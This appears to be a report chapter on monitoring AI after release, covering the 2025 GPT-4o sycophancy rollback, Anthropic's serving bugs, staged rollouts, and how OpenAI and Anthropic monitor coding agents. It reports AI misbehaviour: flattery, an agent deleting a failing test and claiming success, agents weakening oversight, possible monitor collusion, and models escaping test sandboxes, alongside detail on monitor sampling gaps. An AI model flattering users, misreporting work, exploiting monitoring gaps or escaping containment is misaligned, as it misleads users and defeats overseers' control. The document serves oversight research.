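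Outside auditors can also check thresholds for themselves. They could write their own test conversations, run them through the monitor and compare the result with the company's figure. This would be much stronger evidence than a record that the company had held a review.

Several participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If the team that runs the shop's classifier also writes the test conversations, the team can reach 90 per cent by training the classifier on those conversations, with little benefit to real customers. Someone else should write the tests and replace them often. A company may also be tempted to relax a threshold it keeps crossing, so it should record who approved the change and why.

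For rare and severe harms, a company can base the risk indicator on something it can measure before harm occurs, rather than on a count of harms. Examples are a model's score on a test of dangerous skills and the number of systems an agent has permission to change. The company would then require stronger controls once the indicator reached a certain level. Choosing that level is hard, since participants in the NIST workshops lacked established baselines even for judging whether ordinary performance had declined.

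## Updates that passed testing and failed in use, from 2025

A company can set a threshold only for something it measures. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025, it tested the new version's mathematics, coding and handling of dangerous requests, and checked whether users liked its answers. It had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them whatever they say. The update passed the tests, but OpenAI started removing it four days after the release began.

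### The GPT-4o update

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The internal names of the two versions come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
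|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier update, "GG" |
| Thursday 24 April | It begins releasing the new update, "HH" |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the release |
| 26 and 27 April | Staff watch early use and feedback, and users complain of absurd flattery |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation |
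| Monday 28 April | It begins a rollback to GG, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI changed the system prompt to contain the problem. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the earlier instructions, which told the model to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI could change that text in minutes, but instructions affect a model's answers less than training does. The full rollback took longer because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

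Before the release, most of the evidence had looked good. The new version did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one. Users preferred the new version's answers and, according to four employees, those who had it were more likely to come back each day. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they had little bearing on flattery.

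Before each launch, expert testers talk to the new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because users had liked it, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

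The decision gave too much weight to users' approval, which had little bearing on the testers' concern. People tend to like flattery, so users would probably approve of a sycophantic model even if the testers were right. The shoe shop had a similar problem when its chatbot and the program checking its replies relied on the same outdated page.

### How thumbs-up data may have caused the flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

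Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs data give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs data have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer's lead is

lead = 0.2 × (1 − *w*) − 0.4 × *w* = 0.2 − 0.6 × *w*.

Training favours honesty as long as *w* is below one third. If two changes to the training each add 0.2 to the weight of user approval, either would be harmless alone, but together they raise *w* from zero to 0.4, and training then favours the flattering answer. OpenAI had tested its changes separately before combining them, and its early assessment was that several of them together may have made the model more flattering. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

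The rollback did not fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, before HH was released, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. These cases do not prove that sycophancy caused the crises, but if it contributed, the versions that stayed in use probably did more harm than HH, which most users had for less than a week.

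### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to expert testers, improve its evaluations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI had promised earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

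OpenAI kept the promise on testing. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on a fixed set of conversations and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. The two methods agree fairly well, which is good evidence of an improvement. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the scoring methods for training and testing miss the same forms of flattery, the model could have learned those forms undetected.

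The promise to block launches is harder to check, because the public may never hear of a model that OpenAI held back. The company also still had a commercial reason to favour the kind of measure that had misled it. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

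In June 2026, OpenAI described a more ambitious test in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Staff take recent conversations, remove identifying details and the old model's last reply, and have the candidate model write a new reply. An automated grader then counts each kind of bad behaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic to check whether those counts predicted the model's behaviour.

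In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations. For the 13 behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts of the rates were on average no better than assuming that nothing would change. One forecast, for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search, was 21 times too low. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service.

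The method might well have revealed the GPT-4o fault, since flattery was common enough to appear in a modest sample. OpenAI might have noticed it even without a grader for flattery, because an automated audit also searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues report that this audit would have exposed the calculator fault before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. But the simulation replaces only one reply, so it would not have shown how weeks of flattery affect a person. It also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI still uses the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for that model, which produced about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor.

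### Three bugs in the software around Claude

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem, the analysis engineers write after a service fails. A fault in the software that runs a model can also make its answers worse, even when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three such overlapping bugs.

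| Fault | Duration in 2025 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September, with the fix reaching further platforms until at least 16 September | The system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | A faulty setting put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code |
| Faulty word selection | Late August to 4 September for one model and 12 September for another | Software sometimes discarded the most probable next word |

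The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of requests. If one of a user's messages went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

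The third bug went back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a second fault it had been hiding. In risk-management terms, the workaround was a control against an event that nobody had identified. A test for dropped words after the removal might have caught the mistake, but it could also have missed it, because the bug came and went depending on unrelated operations.

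Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month because the first complaints resembled the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Negative reports rose sharply on the day of the server change, but staff did not connect the two.

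Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software and said it would run them continuously on the live systems. It added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut for selecting words with an exact calculation. It also planned tools for investigating complaints without exposing more of users' conversations.

Those earlier changes did not prevent a similar episode six months later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three product changes. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning, and engineers took 34 days to reverse it. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. For 15 days, a bug cleared it at every later step instead, so Claude kept losing the reasons for what it was doing. The third, an instruction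 to write less, lasted four days and lowered scores by 3 per cent on one evaluation that Anthropic ran only after making the change.

Many Anthropic employees had been using different versions of the product from customers (InfoQ, 2026). An outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. The symptoms she described closely match the postmortem, though it does not confirm all her claims. The second episode shows that Anthropic had applied its 2025 repairs too narrowly, but it does not show that they failed, because continuous checks on Anthropic's servers would not necessarily reveal faults in a product built on top of them.

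### How often people notice before the monitors

Microsoft also detects many failures through complaints. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 with an equal number from the company's other cloud services. It is the source of the 38.3 per cent figure for incidents that people reported.

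| Measure | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to contain an incident, in the study's own units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The monitors for generative AI missed more incidents and raised more false alarms than those for other services, so Microsoft could not have fixed them just by making them more sensitive. Many were adapted from tools for other services, and could detect when a server returned an error but not when it returned a fluent, useless answer. The monitors may also have done worse because the generative AI services were new, since 45.9 per cent were still in development or preview.

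Two researchers classified a smaller set of serious incidents by symptom, cause and repair, and their classifications agreed closely. Bad output was the symptom in 14.5 per cent of incidents, including 3.8 per cent in which content filters malfunctioned. The rest involved slow or failing services and failed deployments. Code bugs caused 21.5 per cent of incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6 per cent of all incidents by changing code, because writing and releasing a correction takes time. They used rollback in 15.2 per cent and improvised measures, such as limiting one user's requests, in 22.4 per cent.

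These figures come from one company and end in early 2024, and Microsoft withheld the absolute numbers. They also cover only incidents that somebody noticed, so a chatbot that became slightly more flattering would be missing from the data if nobody had complained. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some harms are so spread out that companies can learn of them only from the people affected.

### Releasing an update in steps

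A company can release an update in stages, as OpenAI did with access to its early models. It might start with 1 per cent of users, then move to 10 per cent, then everyone, waiting at each step. Engineers often call the first group a canary group. A comparison group keeps the old version during the same days, so that a holiday or a news event affects both groups equally. Before starting, the company writes down stop criteria, which specify what result will halt the release and who will halt it. It also keeps the old version ready for a rollback.

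OpenAI released the HH update to everyone in about a day, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If it had stopped at 1 per cent over the weekend, at most about five million people would have received the update. But there would also have been fewer complaints, and they would have been easier to dismiss. OpenAI's A/B test had already been a small release with a comparison group, and the company had taken its result as a reason to go ahead.

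A comparison group helps only if the company measures the right thing in the right place. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a test at the 5 per cent level, a company needs about this many graded answers from each group:

answers needed = 10.5 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

If the share of flattering answers had risen from 2 to 6 per cent, grading about 500 answers from each group would have been enough to detect the rise. OpenAI had plenty of data for this but was not grading answers for flattery.

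Anthropic's routing fault would have been much harder to see in an overall average than in a comparison between types of server. Suppose a healthy server gives a bad answer 10 per cent of the time and a wrong server 50 per cent. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to wrong servers, the overall rate rises only to 10.3 per cent, and the company needs about 187,000 graded answers from each group to detect the rise. If 16 per cent of requests are misrouted, it needs about 600 from each group. If it compares the two types of server directly, it needs only about 25 from each. Evaluating the live servers, as Anthropic decided to do, can therefore be far more effective than running a larger evaluation elsewhere, provided that staff look at each type of server separately.

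Stop criteria are most useful when the evidence conflicts, because a team that wants to launch can usually find a reason to trust the favourable results. OpenAI could have decided beforehand that an unexplained objection from expert testers would delay a release until somebody measured the problem. A suitable rule for Anthropic would have been to reverse the latest server change whenever complaints doubled within a day of it. Such a rule will sometimes reverse a harmless change, but little is lost if the change was routine.

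Testers would also have had to wait to see the idle-session bug, since it appeared only after a user had left a session for an hour. Anthropic now plans "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release, and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable. A soak period would probably have exposed this bug if the people trying the change had used the public version and returned to old sessions. To catch sycophancy, a soak period would need to be long enough to show how people fare after weeks of use.

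To roll back an update, a company has to know which change to reverse. Anthropic had several changes active at once, and it reversed one of them for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not been able to reproduce the bug in that model. The old version also has to be good enough to return to. OpenAI rolled back quickly, but only to an earlier version, GG. Testing both versions for sycophancy would have shown how much of the problem remained.

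### Measuring sensitive conversations before and after a fix

During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's investigators were looking for misuse such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. By October 2025 the company had definitions and classifiers for three kinds of sensitive conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common each was and how far an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired answers.

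| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired answers in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall on difficult test cases, by automated grading | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall on difficult cases, by clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |

Of 800 million weekly users, 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million people. The automated results in the table are calculated from OpenAI's scores for compliance with its rules. On psychosis and mania, for instance, compliance rose from 27 to 92 per cent, so undesired answers fell from 73 to 8 per cent.

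All three methods show an improvement, but by different amounts. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two methods compared it with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, and random disagreement makes a change look smaller. If each clinician misjudges 15 per cent of answers at random, two clinicians will agree about 75 per cent of the time. A true fall in undesired answers from 40 to 10 per cent would look like a fall from 43 to 22 per cent, a reduction of 49 per cent instead of 75. Even so, the clinicians' figures are a useful check on an automated grader that may share the model's mistakes.

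The figures for real traffic are also uncertain because the conversations are rare. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results, and that its future figures may not be comparable with these. OpenAI also introduced other safeguards around the same time, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models, so comparing two periods can't show how much the new training contributed. A randomly assigned comparison group could have separated the effects, but it would have left some people in distress with the weaker version.

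A fix can also make ordinary conversations worse, for instance if a chatbot treats every sad remark as an emergency. When OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise danger that builds up over time, it also checked everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them.

### What a company's own measurements can establish

OpenAI can compare millions of real conversations before and after a change, which no outsider can do, so its figures are good evidence of whether a defined kind of answer has become more or less common. They are weaker evidence about harm, because they do not cover what happens to users after the conversation ends. A chatbot may give fewer undesired answers to people with suicidal thoughts without reducing the number who hurt themselves.

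The company also decides what to count, which traffic to include and which results to publish. The simulation study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Outside tests can compensate for some of this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over long conversations. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

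A company can make its figures more credible by publishing forecasts before a release and the results afterwards. Outsiders could then see when it was wrong, though they would still have to trust its counts. OpenAI did only part of this for GPT-5.4. It fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, but it had updated its method after the model's release, and it published the forecasts and results together. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence often depends on private conversations that only the developer can see, so it tried its simulation on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, but they identified the better of two models more often than chance. An outside researcher with access to a model could use the same method to check a developer's claim that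 an update reduced a particular fault.

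## How AI agents are monitored at work, from 2025

A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only when a person acts on it, but an agent can act by itself. If the shoe shop let its chatbot issue refunds and tidy the order database, the chatbot could pay the wrong customers or delete a year of records within seconds. Monitoring can reveal an agent's mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and strategies that nobody approved, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. The primer also says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

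Agent monitors often work on the transcript, the step-by-step record of what a system saw, reasoned, wrote and did in one session, because each step may look harmless on its own. Suppose the shop asks its agent to free some disk space. The agent lists the folders, opens a note, finds a folder of old orders that nobody has used for months, and deletes it. A filter that judged these commands one at a time would probably allow them all. But according to the note, the folder held the only proof of purchase for shoes still under guarantee. A reviewer has to see both the note and the deletion to recognise the mistake.

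In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) had a language model judge 8,600 transcripts of real programming work, some from a public dataset and some from her own organisation, Transluce. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. The deletion was visible only earlier in the transcript, not in the agent's final message. The judge marked a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse. It found severe cases of overselling success in 1.8 per cent of the public sessions, and severe cases of weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 per cent.

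### Before, during or after the action

An operator can check an action before the agent takes it, send an alert while the session is running, or review the transcript afterwards.

| Timing | What it can achieve | Main cost | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Prevents the harm | The agent waits for each check | Stops legitimate work |
| During the session | Limits harm that continues or spreads | People must be on call | Interrupts a reviewer, and perhaps the agent |
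| After the session | Allows repairs and helps prevent a repeat | Reviewers' time and computing, which sampling can reduce | Wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time |

Only a check that runs before an action can stop a single destructive command. After Claude models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic built a classifier to block such actions in its own test environments. If a model aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic gave no figures for how much this slows the work or how often it blocks harmless actions.

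False alarms add up over a long session. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and the classifier wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones. The chance that the agent finishes without a wrongful block is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the classifier would wrongly interrupt nearly one session in five. An operator can reduce the problem by checking only actions that are hard to reverse. If a session has ten such actions, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent interrupts about one session in ten.

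Blocking also takes time and computing power. If each of the 200 actions adds 500 words to the transcript and the monitor rereads all of it before the next action, it reads about 10 million words in the session, compared with 100,000 for one review at the end. Software can reuse some of the earlier work, but the agent still has to wait for each check. If each check takes two seconds, the session takes almost seven minutes longer.

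An alert during the session does not delay the agent, but a person may see it too late. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions in half an hour. A person who sees the alert after 30 minutes can't prevent a file deletion that happened in the first minute, but can still stop the agent from repeating an error across thousands of records.

Reviewing agents' actions afterwards takes the fewest resources, and it suits harm that people can undo. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic relies on later review mainly for actions that staff can reverse, or whose harm is small compared with the value of discovering the behaviour. Anthropic also runs its most autonomous internal agents in isolated environments or behind blocking classifiers, and an automated reviewer checks changes to infrastructure code before they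 take effect.

### How OpenAI monitors its coding agents

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9 per cent of its internal coding-agent traffic. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. OpenAI sent the more severe cases to people within 30 minutes. Faster checks could eventually take place before an agent acts instead of afterwards, according to IT Brief Australia.

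In its first five months, the system covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them set off moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the monitor. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim of its own.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read carefully. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised no more than one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions. The low rate could mean the agents rarely misbehave or the monitor misses a lot.

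IT Brief Australia also reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as others that people might have missed. This is weak evidence of high recall, because employees tend to report what is easy to notice. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, 30 times blatantly and 70 times subtly, and employees report 20 of the blatant cases. A monitor that catches all 30 blatant cases and 20 subtle ones would flag every reported case and 30 others, but its recall would be only 50 per cent.

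The evidence would be even weaker if there were few reports. If employees had reported ten cases and the monitor had flagged all ten, its true recall on such cases could still be as low as 74 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. OpenAI's deliberate tests could provide a better estimate, but only if OpenAI also counted the tests that raised no alert.

The coverage figure depends on which traffic OpenAI counts. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside check of the system as it stood on 21 July. Rein works for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Kaufman for Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrusted models safely. They had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen of its staff.

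*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives METR's estimates of how much internal agent traffic OpenAI's monitoring system covered. The system was set up to monitor 99.2 per cent of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For other internal agents, which used OpenAI's strongest models through a programming interface, the figure was roughly 75 to 94 per cent, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. On these estimates, their traffic was about 8 to 30 times as likely to go unmonitored as Codex traffic. OpenAI was changing the system during the check, so coverage may have improved since.

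### How much Anthropic examines

For much of its internal traffic, Anthropic reads only a sample. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the system in an appendix, and an independent commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the sampling rates. One monitor reads only the model's output, including its reasoning. A second also reads the input, such as the user's instructions and the results of earlier actions.

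| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use, from elsewhere | Output only | 5% |
| Actions with significant effects, from common coding-agent software | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
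| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The rates apply to single exchanges, and a session usually contains many. An agent's later inputs normally repeat earlier parts of the session, so a step can reach the second monitor even if the exchange in which it first appeared was not sampled. According to the commentary, roughly half the text from common agent software reaches this monitor at some point. In April, the second monitor also checked everything the first had flagged.

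The second monitor then flagged about 1 per cent of the ordinary traffic it examined. Real cases are so rare that nearly all flags are false, as with the ten harmful conversations in a million. A further stage therefore discarded 95 per cent of the flags, and summarising software picked out the most worrying of the rest. Researchers read about 50 sessions a week across both monitors. Anthropic expects staff who confirm a serious case to reverse its effects, look for similar ones, and then change the controls or the model's training. Anthropic had not tested how well these investigations work.

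In one case from the August report, an employee's agents were working on a sensitive computing cluster outside the monitoring system. Anthropic discovered the problem only because one of the agents deleted many other jobs. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models, so some of the low rates in the table may be out of date.

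### The chance of catching one event

Suppose a harmful event leaves five independent traces, such as five actions in separate exchanges, and the monitor examines each exchange with probability *p*. The chance that it examines at least one trace is

chance of examining the event = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

The monitor must then recognise the harm, and the later stage must pass the case to a person. If the monitor recognises 90 per cent of harmful cases and the later stage passes on 80 per cent of those, their combined recall is 72 per cent. Multiplying the two chances gives the last column of the table.

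| Sampling rate | Monitor examines at least one trace | Event reaches a person |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 55% |
| 5% | 23% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.07% |

Simple multiplication assumes a monitor that misses one trace would miss the others too. If the monitor had an independent chance of catching the event in each trace it examined, the result at a 25 per cent sampling rate would be 58 per cent instead of 55. But if all five traces were in the same exchange, the monitor would have only a 25 per cent chance of examining any of them. The calculation also leaves out the first monitor. If an agent's reasoning reveals what it is doing, that monitor may catch an event in common agent software even when the second never samples it.

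At low sampling rates, better recall hardly helps. A perfect monitor that examined 0.2 per cent of exchanges would still miss 99 per cent of such events. An event would have to leave about 350 traces for the monitor to have an even chance of detecting it. The same rate is adequate for studying common behaviour. If agents take the same shortcut 10,000 times, the sample will contain about 20 examples.

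The recall figures are uncertain too, because real misbehaviour may be easier or harder to recognise than the test examples. Anthropic tested its April monitors on a benchmark in which agents pursue a hidden side task, and the second monitor flagged between 94 and 97 per cent of attempts. The first flagged only 72 per cent of a set of artificial reasoning passages, partly because it sometimes did not flag a harmful action that the model had considered and then rejected.

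Better detection also brought more alerts. When Anthropic let the second monitor reason before giving its verdict, it detected 93 per cent of 69 sessions on another benchmark, up from 70 per cent. It also flagged 1 per cent of ordinary traffic, up from 0.3 per cent.

The later stage is a possible weak point because it discards so much. Anthropic planted five staged transcripts in a day's traffic, and this stage passed on four of them. With only five cases, the true pass-on rate could be from under 30 per cent to over 99 per cent. The stage also failed to pass on two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted many computing jobs, although the monitor had flagged both. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the stage focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. An operator should therefore measure recall from the original event to the person who reads the alert, not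 just at the first monitor.

Anthropic expects a model that deliberately misbehaves to do so more than once, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it. It calculates that if a model acts independently at each opportunity, there is about a 63 per cent chance of either no harmful act or at least two, even at the rate that makes exactly one most likely.

More than half of that 63 per cent is the chance that the model never acts, so the figure is less reassuring than it sounds. With many opportunities, the model has a 37 per cent chance of never acting, a 37 per cent chance of acting once and a 26 per cent chance of acting more than once. If it acts at all, it is therefore more likely than not to act only once. The argument is stronger for a model that misbehaves often.

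All these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way whether or not the monitor will examine its work. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware agent could in principle predict some of the gaps in the monitor's coverage. It thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit these gaps, so it treated them much like lower recall. Anthropic would need to make that judgement again for a more capable model.

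### What it means to find nothing

If staff examine *N* randomly chosen sessions and find no harm, the true rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. At a 95 per cent confidence level, the highest rate that fits the result is about

upper limit = 3 / (*N* × recall).

The shoe shop used the same reasoning after 30 replays without an error, which left a possible failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

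Zhang's judge found severe weakening of monitoring or review in 0.0 per cent of 3,671 sessions in Transluce's own traffic. If that means no cases and the judge misses none, the true rate is probably below 0.08 per cent, so an organisation with 100,000 similar sessions could still have about 80 severe cases. If the judge detects only half of severe cases, the limit doubles to 0.16 per cent. Missed cases are a realistic concern because Zhang took particular care to avoid false positives in severe cases, and a stricter judge usually misses more.

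The limit also applies only to sessions like those in the sample. In the public dataset, the rate was 1.9 per cent, more than 20 times the limit for Transluce's traffic. A company that found nothing among its expert programmers would still know little about how agents behave for its customers or how a newer model will behave.

OpenAI's lack of alerts at the highest level is harder to interpret, even though it covers far more sessions. If the monitor detected every case of scheming, zero alerts in 20 million sessions would mean that the true rate was probably below one in 6 million. But OpenAI has no confirmed real cases of scheming with which to measure the monitor's recall, the share of cases it detects. If it detected only one case in a thousand, the upper limit on the rate would be about one in 7,000, and if it could never detect scheming, it would raise no alerts however common scheming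 was. Staged cases help to measure recall if they resemble what a scheming model would really do.

### Models that monitor their own kind

People cannot read tens of millions of transcripts, so companies use language models as monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build these monitors from their own models. The paper separates three claims: that monitors cover every internal use, that they can detect misbehaviour, and that they can be trusted. A monitor could do well on the first two and still fail if it detected a problem and did not report it.

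Critics object that a company using its newest model to monitor copies of that model is relying on a system it has reason to doubt. If the model were scheming, the monitor might deliberately fail to report another copy. Even without scheming, the monitor could fail because copies of a model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. For example, it may accept the same bad justification that the agent did.

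A researcher who works on OpenAI's system has replied that the company checks every session several times with different monitors, including older models. He thinks the most powerful models are still best for the main monitor, partly because most of the misbehaviour OpenAI sees comes from agents that are too determined to finish a task. A monitor presumably has little reason to hide that. But this argument relies on misbehaviour OpenAI has already detected, and the objection is about misbehaviour that its monitors might conceal.

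Anthropic has looked for direct evidence of collusion. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and evaluation, a substantial minority of them chosen at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign that a model had deliberately altered a score. Anthropic also ran small tests of whether a monitor would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and observed nothing worrying. This second result is weaker because another Claude model did most of the grading and the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

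Using several monitors helps only to the extent that they miss different cases. If three monitors each miss 20 per cent of harmful sessions independently, all three will miss only 0.8 per cent. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, together they will miss slightly more than 10 per cent, and adding a fourth similar monitor will hardly change that. Older models from the same company may well share some blind spots with the newest one. A model from another developer might share fewer, but the company would have to run it on its own machines or send confidential code outside the company.

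An operator can estimate the shared misses by having people read a random sample of sessions that no monitor flagged, and by planting test cases written by people. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so the operator needs to repeat these checks. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test claims about their monitors, and Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. These evaluators could choose the test cases and count the misses that a company's own monitors would never report.

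## What monitoring missed in 2026 and what was changed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had also entered real organisations' systems, and that nobody had noticed for months.

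Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday they had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. On Monday the company began contacting the three organisations, and the two it could reach had not detected anything.

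Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards in its released products to measure how well a model could carry out a cyberattack if nothing stopped it. The models kept their ordinary safety training. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data, an exercise known as capture the flag. Anthropic had told each model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

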